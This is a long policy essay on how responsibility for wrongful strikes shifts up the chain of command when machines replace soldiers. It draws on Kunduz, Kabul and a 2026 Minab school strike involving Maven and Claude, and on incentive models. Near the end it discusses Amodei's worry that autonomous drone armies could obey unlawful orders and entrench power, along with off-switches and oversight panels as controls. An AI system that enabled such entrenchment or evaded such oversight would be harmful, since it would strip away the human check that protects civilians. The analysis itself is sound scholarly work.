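A soldier refuses a particular order after seeing at least some of the facts, whereas a supplier refuses a whole category of uses in advance. Anthropic's restriction would have kept Claude out of every fully autonomous weapon, including one that could attack only unmanned vehicles in an empty desert. It would not have barred an unlawful strike that a human ordered with Claude's help, though another rule in the contract might have. A sergeant outside a house can see children's clothes on the washing line, but the company would usually not know about the strike at all.

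Unlike a soldier, a supplier is normally legally free to refuse for any reason, so it can object to a use that is lawful but, in its view, reckless. Its refusal is therefore easier to criticise as an attempt to make policy than a soldier's would be.

A supplier is also easier to replace than a platoon that refuses orders on grounds of conscience, provided that a rival has a comparable product. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But its published clause on autonomous weapons bars the system from directing them independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's own directive contains no general requirement for human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

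Replacing a supplier that refuses may still take months, and the refusal can make officials explain in public what they intend to do with the system. Officials would find it much harder to get around a refusal by every capable supplier. Competition makes this unlikely, and an agreement among the suppliers could raise antitrust problems.

Employees can object too. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

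## What has happened to commanders and operators after wrongful strikes

Courts have convicted very few people after mistaken strikes, so commanders have little reason to fear conviction. Most of the penalties that officers do receive come from their own superiors.

### Convictions for command responsibility

In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić, the commander of the Čelebići prison camp, of crimes his guards had committed. The judgment was the first by an international tribunal since Nuremberg and Tokyo to analyze command responsibility at length. But the judges also found that Mucić had taken part in unlawfully imprisoning civilians, so his conviction was not based on command responsibility alone.

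The tribunal indicted 161 people and convicted about 90. Its headline statistics do not separate command responsibility from other forms of liability, but only a handful of convictions rested entirely on the doctrine and became final. They include those of:

- Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav army general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik (seven and a half years);
- Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army commander whose subordinates murdered and mistreated prisoners (three and a half years);
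- Rasim Delić, a Bosnian army chief who failed to stop foreign fighters from abusing captives (three years);
- Amir Kubura, a Bosnian brigade commander who failed to punish looting properly (two years).

These sentences are short compared with the life sentence of Stanislav Galić, whom the judges held directly responsible for the attacks on civilians in Sarajevo.

The list understates how often superiors have been held responsible for their subordinates' crimes. If a general both ordered a massacre and failed to prevent it, judges convict the general for the order and impose a heavier sentence because of the high rank. Prosecutors have often struggled when the superior gave no order. The ICC has convicted only one person under Article 28, Jean-Pierre Bemba, and its appeal judges acquitted him.

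In all four cases on the list, the subordinates had committed crimes deliberately. None involved a crew that hit the wrong building by mistake.

### How US military law charges commanders

More is known about mistaken American strikes than about most others, partly because the journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon for its records. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which applies to American service members, has no separate offence of command responsibility. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Military Commissions Act, including a "should have known" standard, but that law applies to foreign detainees such as those at Guantánamo Bay. To charge an American commander, prosecutors have to use an ordinary offence such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty.

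The best-known attempt to hold commanders responsible followed the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Prosecutors charged the company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, over the killings. The judge told the military jury that it could hold Medina responsible for his men's crimes only if he had actually known about them, and the jury acquitted him in 1971. The army dropped its charges against the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, who was accused of helping to cover up the massacre, but it then demoted him one rank, censured him and took away a medal.

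Dereliction is easier to prove than manslaughter. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) argues that dereliction is a more realistic charge than a war crime for a mistaken strike, because it requires no proof of intent. Under current sentencing rules, negligent dereliction that causes a death carries at most 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban had occupied. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. When its targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew looked for a building nearby that matched the description from forces on the ground, and chose the hospital.

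People had several chances to stop the attack. The crew asked for more detail about the target, but the answers did not reveal the mistake. Just before firing, it sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, which had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. Hospital staff phoned the American military during the attack, but the firing continued for some time.

The military investigated the gunship's crew, the special forces on the ground and the headquarters, and disciplined 16 people, including a general. It removed one officer from command, reprimanded seven people, sent letters of counselling to six and ordered two to retrain. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that nobody faced criminal charges, because the Pentagon concluded that the attack was unintentional and that no one involved knew the building was a hospital.

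Critics replied that an attack made in ignorance could still be a war crime. Alex Whiting, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Hathaway and Khan cite, thought the attack might be one under a recklessness standard. In his view, the clearest case would be a commander who had time to reflect but did not care whether a target was civilian. The published findings describe confusion and haste more than indifference.

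### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military was looking for a car carrying explosives for the Islamic State. It followed a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American charity, and interpreted ordinary behaviour as signs of a plot. Hathaway and Khan report that analysts found it suspicious that someone loaded a package "gingerly" and that someone closed a gate behind the car.

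The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed this. He found no violation of the law of war and left any discipline to commanders.

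In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior generals to punish nobody for the Kabul drone strike. A Pentagon spokesman blamed a breakdown in procedures rather than negligence or poor leadership. The Kabul strike killed fewer people than the Kunduz strike, but it set a more troubling precedent because the Pentagon admitted serious errors and did not announce even a reprimand.

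### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead and the local prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

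The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls had separated it from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. But American target lists still classified the building as military. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of such failures rather than from one catastrophic decision.

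The site was entered into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and manage targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven is a decision-support system, so people still had to approve the strike. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (March 2026), the legal scholar Marta Bo considered human error the key factor and thought it unlikely that Claude, the Anthropic model used with Maven, was the primary cause.

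Later reporting gives AI a larger, though still indirect, role. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

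Who was to blame depends partly on whether Maven could flag old data in February. Bo wrote that platforms of this kind can already do so. If Maven could, someone may have configured it badly or ignored its warnings. If it could not, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist, and investigators would need to find out who had led them to think it did.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. A review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

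In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission also found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying that intelligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding.

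The mission's finding would not be enough to convict an officer. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court would have to identify a person who knew of the risk. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may have had no part in the attack, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's remarks. Bo argues that the failure to verify the target was so gross that it would be hard to deny intent or recklessness. That argument would be stronger if the people who approved the target had seen a recent image.

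In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the strike on an Iranian school. A general from outside Central Command led it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release.

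On 22 November, after the elections of 3 November, the Russian site 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026, drawing on an article in The Atlantic). The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no sanction against anyone involved has become public.

### Command accountability and its sanctions

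James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2021 article on AI weapons that commanders remain answerable for whatever weapons they use. His idea of command accountability is broader than command responsibility because a commander answers to superiors for everything the unit does, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Under this idea, it does not matter whether a drone counts as a subordinate or could have a guilty mind.

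After two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the US Navy removed both captains. It also removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the fleet and was aboard neither ship. His superiors said they had lost confidence in his ability to command, and they did not have to prove that he had caused the collisions.

The table sets out the main sanctions available to the American armed forces and the standard for each.

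| Sanction | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A court-martial | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Nonjudicial punishment, such as a fine or loss of rank | The commander | Proof beyond reasonable doubt under army rules; more likely than not under navy rules |
| Written reprimand | A general or other superior | No trial; usually based on an investigation's finding that the failure more likely than not occurred |
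| Relief from command | A senior commander | Loss of confidence in the officer, with no fixed standard of proof |
| Delayed or blocked promotion | The service, the president or the Senate | For an official delay, cause to believe the officer is unqualified; the Senate needs no stated reason |

A reprimand can end a career if it goes into the file that promotion boards read. An army officer who wants it removed has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it is untrue or unjust.

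These sanctions suit the bus case. A general could remove the commander for failing to assign someone to answer the drone's notices, without proving that the commander knew the drone had trouble with buses. The general could also reprimand whoever gave one operator too many drones to supervise.

But superiors can choose not to use their discretion. The captain of the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, later received a medal for his time in command. Superiors may also have their own reasons to be lenient. A general who reprimands a colonel for hurrying may have to explain who set the deadline. In the Minab case, the pressure for speed came from the administration, which had demanded an overwhelming assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

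Whether an inquiry recommends discipline can also depend on its type. A US Army investigation of an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 recommended none. An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said the investigation was meant to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, filed a complaint with Congress that the army was not taking concerns about the base seriously enough to investigate itself, and told the Associated Press that he wanted an outside investigation.

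### Weak enforcement or honest mistakes

Hathaway and Khan know of no American service member who has been held criminally responsible for the mistaken strikes they studied. One reading is that upward liability is weak in practice. Their best evidence concerns investigations and comes from more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged about 200 of the reports credible, and the unit that carried out a strike often investigated it too.

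Some of the rejections were careless. In 2020 the American-led coalition dismissed a report of three deaths in Mosul, saying it had made no strikes in the area, although its own experts had found one 30 metres from the coordinates. In another case, an officer investigating an attack on a funeral searched the records only for strikes on the nearest cemetery, although the available video showed a house. Investigators who cannot find the strike cannot determine whether an officer was reckless.

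In its records, the military attributed only 4 percent of credible cases to misidentified targets. When New York Times reporters visited the sites of strikes, they found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of cases there. The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so the true figure may differ, but the gap suggests that some misidentifications are missing from the military's records.

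The other reading is that most wrongful strikes are honest mistakes, which criminal law rightly does not punish. Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons relies on this point. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose work Hathaway and Khan discuss, distinguishes reasonable mistakes from unreasonable ones. In 1999 a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge in Serbia without knowing that a train was about to cross it. That mistake may have been reasonable. A few weeks later an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on an outdated map. Milanovic considers that mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since there were many ways to check the target. The CIA, which had chosen the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody was prosecuted.

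This reading explains the lack of convictions better than it explains the lack of lesser penalties. A general does not need to prove recklessness to reprimand someone for using an old map. If nobody receives even a reprimand, as after the Kabul strike, the military has to maintain that no individual was careless enough to deserve one. That may be true of any one strike, but it becomes harder to believe as similar errors recur.

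Both readings may be partly right. Hathaway and Khan distinguish reckless individuals from systems that produce predictable errors even though nobody in them is reckless. Hathaway, who wrote the article's reform proposals without Khan, doubts that punishing more individuals would fix such systems and would rather press states to fix them. So far, Minab appears to be a systemic error of this kind. A court could examine everyone who handled the target and find that each had relied on somebody else's work, or on Maven.

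In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. It did so even though it accepted that the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court convicted the men for helping to deploy the launcher and did not find that any of them had fired the missile. It held that they had no right to take part in the fighting, so they lacked the immunity that protects regular soldiers from ordinary murder charges. They were tried in their absence, and none has served his sentence.

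The most direct evidence for deciding between the two readings would be complete strike files, including chat messages and the images available to each reviewer. Independent investigators could use them to count how often someone knew of a serious, unresolved doubt and went ahead anyway. Enforcement is weak if such cases are common and go unpunished. Finding few of them would support the honest-mistake reading, provided that the files are complete and officers were not avoiding information.

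Researchers could also compare similar errors with different victims. In 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, killed four Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar when he bombed them, mistakenly believing they were attacking him. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter but later dropped the charge. A general found him guilty of dereliction of duty in a nonjudicial hearing, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. If investigators regularly treat attacks on allies more severely than equally careless attacks on foreign civilians, honest error cannot explain the difference. One case is not enough to establish such a pattern, and even American deaths do not always lead to discipline, as with the soldiers killed in Kuwait.

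The unpublished report matters for Minab because it could show whether anyone who approved the target had seen the analyst's 2019 remarks, or had asked for a newer image and been told there was no time.

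## How incentives change when liability moves up the chain

Prosecutions and reprimands come after an attack, but lawmakers also want them to change what people do beforehand. Lippman's *Humanitarian Law* describes criminal liability as an incentive for commanders to make sure their troops obey the laws of war. When a machine replaces the troops, that incentive matters more, because there may be nobody else in the unit with a reason to question an order.

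### A model of an unlawful order

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical. An officer considers giving an unlawful order, and the subordinates who receive it can refuse. A subordinate refuses if:

*expected punishment for obeying + moral cost of obeying > expected cost of refusing*

The expected punishment is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose a sergeant who obeys faces a 5 percent chance of ten years in prison, an expected punishment of half a year, and finds the act itself as hard to bear as another year in prison. Obeying is then as bad as one and a half years in prison. If refusing is as bad as two years, the sergeant obeys. If the chance of prison rises to 15 percent, obeying becomes as bad as two and a half years, and the sergeant refuses.

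The officer gives the order if:

*benefit of the crime > chance of a sanction × severity of the sanction*

A machine has neither the sergeant's fear of prison nor the sergeant's reluctance to kill an innocent person. Moving liability up to the officer can increase the officer's expected punishment, which may make up for the lost fear of prison. It does not replace the reluctance, which was the stronger deterrent when the chance of prison was 5 percent.

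### Three soldiers or one operator

Suppose an attack requires three soldiers, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2. The attack goes ahead only if all three obey, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 percent. If one operator with a machine can do the same work, and is as likely to refuse as each soldier was, the probability rises to 80 percent.

Suppose also that each person present would report the crime with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one of three soldiers reports it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With one operator it is 10 percent. If every report led to a ten-year sentence for the officer, the expected sanction would be 2.7 years with three soldiers and one year with one operator. An officer willing to accept an expected sanction of two years would commit the crime with the operator but not with the soldiers. To deter the officer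 equally in the operator's case, the sentence would have to be 27 years. If only one report in ten led to a conviction, both expected sanctions would fall by the same proportion, so the sentence would still have to be 2.7 times as long.

Even that prison sentence would not keep the number of crimes the same. Of every 100 unlawful orders that officers still gave, 80 would succeed if given to an operator with a machine, compared with 51 if given to three soldiers. The threat of prison would have to prevent another 36 of those 100 orders to keep the number of crimes at 51.

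A refused order can also get an officer into trouble. Suppose each refusal is as bad for the officer as a year in prison. Three soldiers block an order almost as often as they carry it out, so this risk adds nearly a year to the expected penalty for each successful crime, compared with a quarter of a year with one operator. The sentence needed for equal deterrence then rises from 27 years to 34.

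The table leaves out that extra cost and compares several arrangements, using the same rates of refusal and reporting.

| Arrangement | Attack goes ahead | Someone or something exposes it | Sentence needed for equal deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three soldiers, all of them needed | 51% | 27% | 10 years |
| Three soldiers, any two of them enough | 90% | 27% | 10 years |
| One operator and a machine | 80% | 10% | 27 years |
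| One operator, a machine and a log that reaches investigators 19% of the time | 80% | 27% | 10 years |
| A commander alone with a machine and no log | 100% | 0% | No sentence is long enough |

A larger group restrains an officer only if the task needs most of its members. If any two of three soldiers can carry out an attack, the officer can do without one objector, and the attack is more likely to go ahead than with a single operator. Because clearing a town of its inhabitants takes many willing people and shooting a prisoner takes only one, replacing soldiers with machines removes more of the check on large crimes than on small ones.

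### Refusals that depend on one another

Soldiers in the same unit do not decide independently. If seeing one comrade obey makes the other two each refuse only 5 percent of the time, the attack by three soldiers goes ahead 72 percent of the time instead of 51. If all three always decide alike, the figure is 80 percent, the same as for one operator. Each soldier may also leave the reporting to the others. If that lowers each one's chance of reporting from 10 percent to about 3.5 percent, three witnesses are no more likely to expose the crime than one operator.

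*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who depends on police officers and soldiers to carry out an illegal policy, such as firing on peaceful demonstrators. Each officer or soldier chooses how much effort to put in. Effort brings rewards, but anyone who took part may face prosecution or dismissal if the ruler loses power, and those who did more face heavier penalties. Greece prosecuted members of its security forces within two years of the return to democracy in 1974, whereas courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended.

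In the model, each official chooses the level of effort *e* at which

*P′(e) = T(ē) × K′(e)*

The left side is the extra reward for a little more effort. On the right, *K′(e)* is the extra penalty for that effort if the official is ever held to account. *T(ē)* is the chance that this happens, which is the chance that the ruler falls multiplied by the chance that a later government holds the official to account. *T(ē)* depends on *ē*, the average effort of all officials, because a ruler whose forces work hard is more likely to stay in power.

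This makes officials' expectations of one another self-fulfilling. An official who expects colleagues to work hard concludes that the ruler will survive and that obeying is safe, while one who expects them to work half-heartedly sees a greater risk of a trial and holds back too. A ruler who foresees half-hearted work on an illegal policy may prefer a legal one that officials will carry out energetically. Dragu and Polborn argue that a well-known human rights law can help steer rulers toward legal policies even without harsher penalties, because it gives officials a shared idea of which orders the others will resist.

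Machines weaken both parts of this mechanism. An army of drones maintains high effort whatever its few operators think, so the ruler is more secure and each operator has less reason to fear a future trial. Someone who would refuse 20 percent of unlawful orders as one of thousands of soldiers might refuse fewer as one of ten drone operators. The comparison of 51 with 80 percent held the refusal rate constant, so it probably understates the change in a dictatorship.

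### Logs and longer sentences

A reliable log can restore the chance of exposure. In the example, it has to reach investigators 19 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the two missing soldiers would have reported the crime. A log that investigators always read would expose the crime far more often than three soldiers would, partly because soldiers may forget details or stay silent for fear of reprisals.

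But it does nothing to stop the attack, which still goes ahead 80 percent of the time. A log may also show that an officer approved a target but not why. A soldier could testify that the officer had laughed at a warning about children, but a log would show this only if the system had recorded the conversation. It also matters whether the officer can delete or classify the log. If the chain of command that ordered the attack decides who sees it, the true chance of exposure may be close to zero.

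Longer sentences cannot easily make up for having fewer witnesses. The Rome Statute limits prison terms to 30 years, except in cases of extreme gravity, where it allows life imprisonment. Multiplying sentences by 2.7 would keep a ten-year term under that limit but push a twelve-year term over it. In American military law, the maximum for negligent dereliction that causes a death would have to rise from 18 months to about four years. Judges would also have trouble justifying the increase, since an officer who had one witness is no guiltier than an officer who had three.

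The extra years also may not deter anyone. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much better than lengthening sentences that are already long. An officer who sees a 10 percent chance of 27 years in prison may therefore worry less than one who sees a 27 percent chance of 10 years, even though the expected sentence is the same.

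### When it helps to make a superior pay

Economists have studied a similar transfer of liability in companies. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work. Alan Sykes examined when this is efficient in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). If an employee could pay the full damages, it would matter less whom the victim sued, because the employer and employee could divide the cost by contract. But a delivery driver who cripples someone usually cannot pay, so if only the driver is liable, the threat of damages has a limited effect and the company's prices do not reflect the harm. Making the company pay gives it a reason to hire better drivers and set safer schedules, if it can observe or influence how they drive.

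A drone is an extreme case of a subordinate that cannot pay, so Sykes's reasoning supports upward liability for machines. In one respect the argument is stronger than it is for employees, because an army can inspect a drone's settings and test it a thousand times before using it, while a company cannot see into its driver's mind. The argument is weaker for a deploying commander who has no access to the software and no say in which drones the army buys. Liability can encourage that commander to choose more carefully where and when to fly, but the people who can retrain the recognition model are the ones who need an incentive to improve it.

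Companies are also easier to deter than officers because their penalties are financial. A firm that pays for ten accidents loses about ten times as much as a firm that pays for one, but an officer who has already destroyed one bus and expects to lose command has little more to lose by destroying another.

In a 1997 article on corporate misconduct, Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued that a company liable for every crime by its staff has a reason to prevent those crimes, but also a reason not to investigate or report them, since each discovery brings another penalty. They proposed reducing the penalty for companies that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate with investigators.

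Having fewer witnesses also makes voluntary reporting harder to obtain. In the three-soldier example, an officer who has committed a crime and stays silent faces an expected sentence of 2.7 years, so an offer of two years for confessing is attractive. If the only witness is one operator, the expected sentence falls to one year and the same offer is no longer attractive. Prosecutors would have to offer less than a year, which may be far too lenient for a serious crime.

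Mills (2010), in *Brass-Collar Crime*, offers evidence from companies that holding leaders liable can work. Mills prosecuted and defended US Marines before specialising in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials. Under the Act, executives risk conviction if they knew of the bribes or deliberately avoided finding out. She reports that a surge of prosecutions led companies to transform their compliance efforts, and argues that military commanders, who have much more control over their subordinates than executives do, should face a similar threat.

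More compliance work does not necessarily mean fewer bribes, which are hard to count. A more important limit of the comparison for machines is that the anti-bribery law applies to individuals as well as companies, so the salesperson who pays the bribe can also go to prison. Mills therefore has evidence for holding a superior liable in addition to the subordinate, but not instead.

States have their own reasons to control soldiers. *War is Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen, 2014) explains the laws of war as a way for those in charge to control the people who fight for them. An earlier version of the article, *War as Governance* (2013), concludes that international law helps states build huge armies by making soldiers easier to control. Drones do not loot or desert, so a state that replaces its soldiers with them would need less of this help and might lose one of its selfish reasons for supporting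 the law.

### Bohrer's Jane, Sue and Jill

The value of a subordinate's liability also depends on the order. Bohrer (2012), in *The Superior Orders Defense*, uses principal-agent analysis, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. He compares how different rules on superior orders affect commanders and subordinates, and what lawmakers gain or lose under each. Three imagined members of the armed forces illustrate the problem:

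- Jane receives an order to abuse prisoners or kill villagers. Anyone would expect her to know that it is illegal.
- Sue, a supply sergeant, has to send a battalion large quantities of ammunition that may be unlawful. She has no time to check. If she obeys wrongly, she may enable war crimes on a massive scale, but if she refuses wrongly, a legitimate attack may fail.
- Jill, an air force mechanic, has orders to make a quick engine repair that she vaguely remembers the regulations forbid. If she obeys, the plane may crash. If she refuses a safe and lawful order, she delays an important operation.

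Lawyers have usually looked for one rule to cover all three. Bohrer argues that no single rule is best in every case, and that the law should distinguish between kinds of orders, such as those given in emergencies and those that leave time to think. He adds that paying attention to soldiers like Sue and Jill can make soldiers like Jane less likely to obey.

One of the rules he analyses is *respondeat superior*, which in this debate means excusing the subordinate and holding only the superior liable. An army that replaces soldiers with machines adopts this rule for the soldiers' tasks without anyone choosing it. This may do little harm in Jill's case. If software schedules the repair, the officer in charge already has good reason to want the plane to stay in the air, and liability strengthens that incentive.

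Sue's case is more mixed. A supply program could check every shipment against a list of banned ammunition, which Sue did not have time to do. But it would miss anything nobody had put on the list, and an officer in a hurry might override it. Jane's case is the worst for the rule. Her commander already knows the order is criminal, and her possible refusal was valuable because it did not depend on the commander's good faith.

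### Careless commanders and commanders who intend the crime

A careless commander gains only the time or trouble saved by skipping a precaution, so even a modest sanction can change the decision. Suppose, in the bus case, that leaving the drone's notices unwatched raises the chance of a mistaken attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and that half of such mistakes would end the commander's career, at a loss of ten years' pay. The extra risk then has an expected cost to the commander of a tenth of a year's pay, or more than a month's salary. Assigning somebody to watch a screen for two hours costs much less.

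This result holds without a criminal conviction or a long sentence, as long as the commander believes that superiors will look into mistakes and act on them, which is doubtful after strikes such as the one in Kabul. If the chance of losing the job after a mistake were one in a hundred instead of one in two, the extra risk from leaving the screen unwatched would be worth less than a day's pay, and a busy officer might well take it.

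For a commander who wants the civilians dead, their deaths are the benefit, and better information only helps to bring them about. Such a commander will also hide evidence and choose accomplices, and one operator who will do anything is far easier to find than thirty soldiers who will. If the chosen operator refuses only 2 percent of unlawful orders, the attack in the example goes ahead 98 percent of the time.

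Protection from superiors can reduce an officer's expected punishment to almost nothing. Suppose an officer faces ten years in prison, but only if someone reports the crime and the government falls. If these events are independent and have probabilities of 10 percent and 5 percent, the expected sentence is about 18 days. Raising the sentence to 30 years increases that to about 55 days, which would hardly matter to an officer who is promoted for obeying.

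The same protection would cover human soldiers while the government lasted. But each soldier would have to believe in it, and some would expect it to end when the government fell or no longer needed them. Others would feel safe but still hold back for moral reasons. When the subordinate is a machine, the officer is the only one who has to trust the protection and have no moral objections.

Many commanders fall between these types. An officer may not want to kill civilians but may want a victory badly enough to accept civilian deaths. Upward liability can still influence that officer, but the sanction must outweigh the military benefit as well as the effort of taking care. Officers who earn medals for a victory also tend to be protected from punishment, so the expected sanction may fall just when it needs to rise.

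### Amodei's argument about refusal

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the political version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. AI could remove those limits. He mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He worries about democracies as well as dictatorships, because many safeguards against turning an army on its own citizens rely on large numbers of people.

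Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench its power, while professionally trained humans are "more likely to object". It gives no refusal rates for either. Most of the soldiers at My Lai obeyed, but the argument does not require soldiers to refuse often. If a coup needs a thousand people and each has only a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about one in 23,000, assuming that they decide independently and that all are necessary. Both assumptions are too strong, so the real check is weaker, but a plotter still cannot be sure that everyone will obey.

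Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, respond to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. His proposal does not rely on punishing commanders. A legal review panel or the judiciary could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight and obey it. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

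In the three-soldier example, an independent panel would have to block 36 percent of the unlawful orders that the operator accepted to bring the success rate back down to 51 percent. That looks achievable if the panel sees the orders in time. However, an off switch stops an attack only if someone uses it, whereas soldiers can stop an attack by doing nothing. A government could therefore defeat the panel by keeping it uninformed for an hour. If the weapons had to stay inactive until the panel approved their general mission, the panel's inaction would prevent the attack, though waiting for approval would be a drawback in an emergency.

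Training machines to recognise illegitimate orders would provide something closer to a soldier's conscience. Its reliability would depend on the developer and on anyone who could later retrain the system. Drones with the same training would also tend to obey or refuse the same orders, so adding more of them would not add independent chances of refusal.

### The case for undivided liability

Some people would draw the opposite conclusion from the soldier's replacement by a machine. They think shared responsibility is part of the problem, and that an army works better when one commander answers for everything a system does.

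Sharing blame encourages people to rely on one another's checks. An analyst assumes that the lawyer will catch a mistake, the lawyer assumes that the intelligence is current, and the commander assumes that both have done their jobs. After the school strike in Minab, officials described failures accumulating in this way. If one named officer will lose their command regardless of what the others did, they have a reason to ask each of the others what they checked.

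Undivided liability also leaves the choice of precautions to one person. The commander of a drone unit can compare a roadblock, a smaller attack area and another operator, and choose whichever prevents the most harm for the effort. People who are each liable only for their own task have no reason to make that comparison, so they may all add a form to fill in while nobody sets up a roadblock.

A commander in this position should also want correction. A lawyer who objects to a target could save the commander's career, and an operator who admits to being overloaded reveals a danger the commander would have to answer for. Under divided liability, the same operator might say nothing, because admitting an error could lead to a charge. American aviation relies partly on protecting people who report their errors. Pilots can report unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, and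 those who do so within ten days generally avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The effect on witnesses is the strongest point in favour of undivided liability. A soldier's own liability is a reason to refuse an order, but once the soldier has obeyed, it becomes a reason to keep quiet. An operator who was not liable could report the crime without risking punishment. If that raised the operator's chance of reporting it from 10 percent to 27 percent, the commander would face the same risk of exposure as with three soldiers, and the commander's sentence would not need to increase.

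In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon institute, Filler defends the principle behind this case. He argues that any accountability gap comes from institutional choices rather than the technology, and that delegating a task to a subordinate or a machine does not delegate responsibility for it. Under US Navy regulations, a captain who was asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision still loses her command. Filler explains that the navy removes captains who have not built a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing captains for every failure.

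The example supports undivided career sanctions better than undivided criminal liability. The captain loses her command but does not go to prison for having been asleep. Her officer of the watch is also liable for the collision, and so has a personal reason to keep a lookout. Filler also divides responsibility. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws and operators for using systems properly, while commanders keep ultimate responsibility for authorising them.

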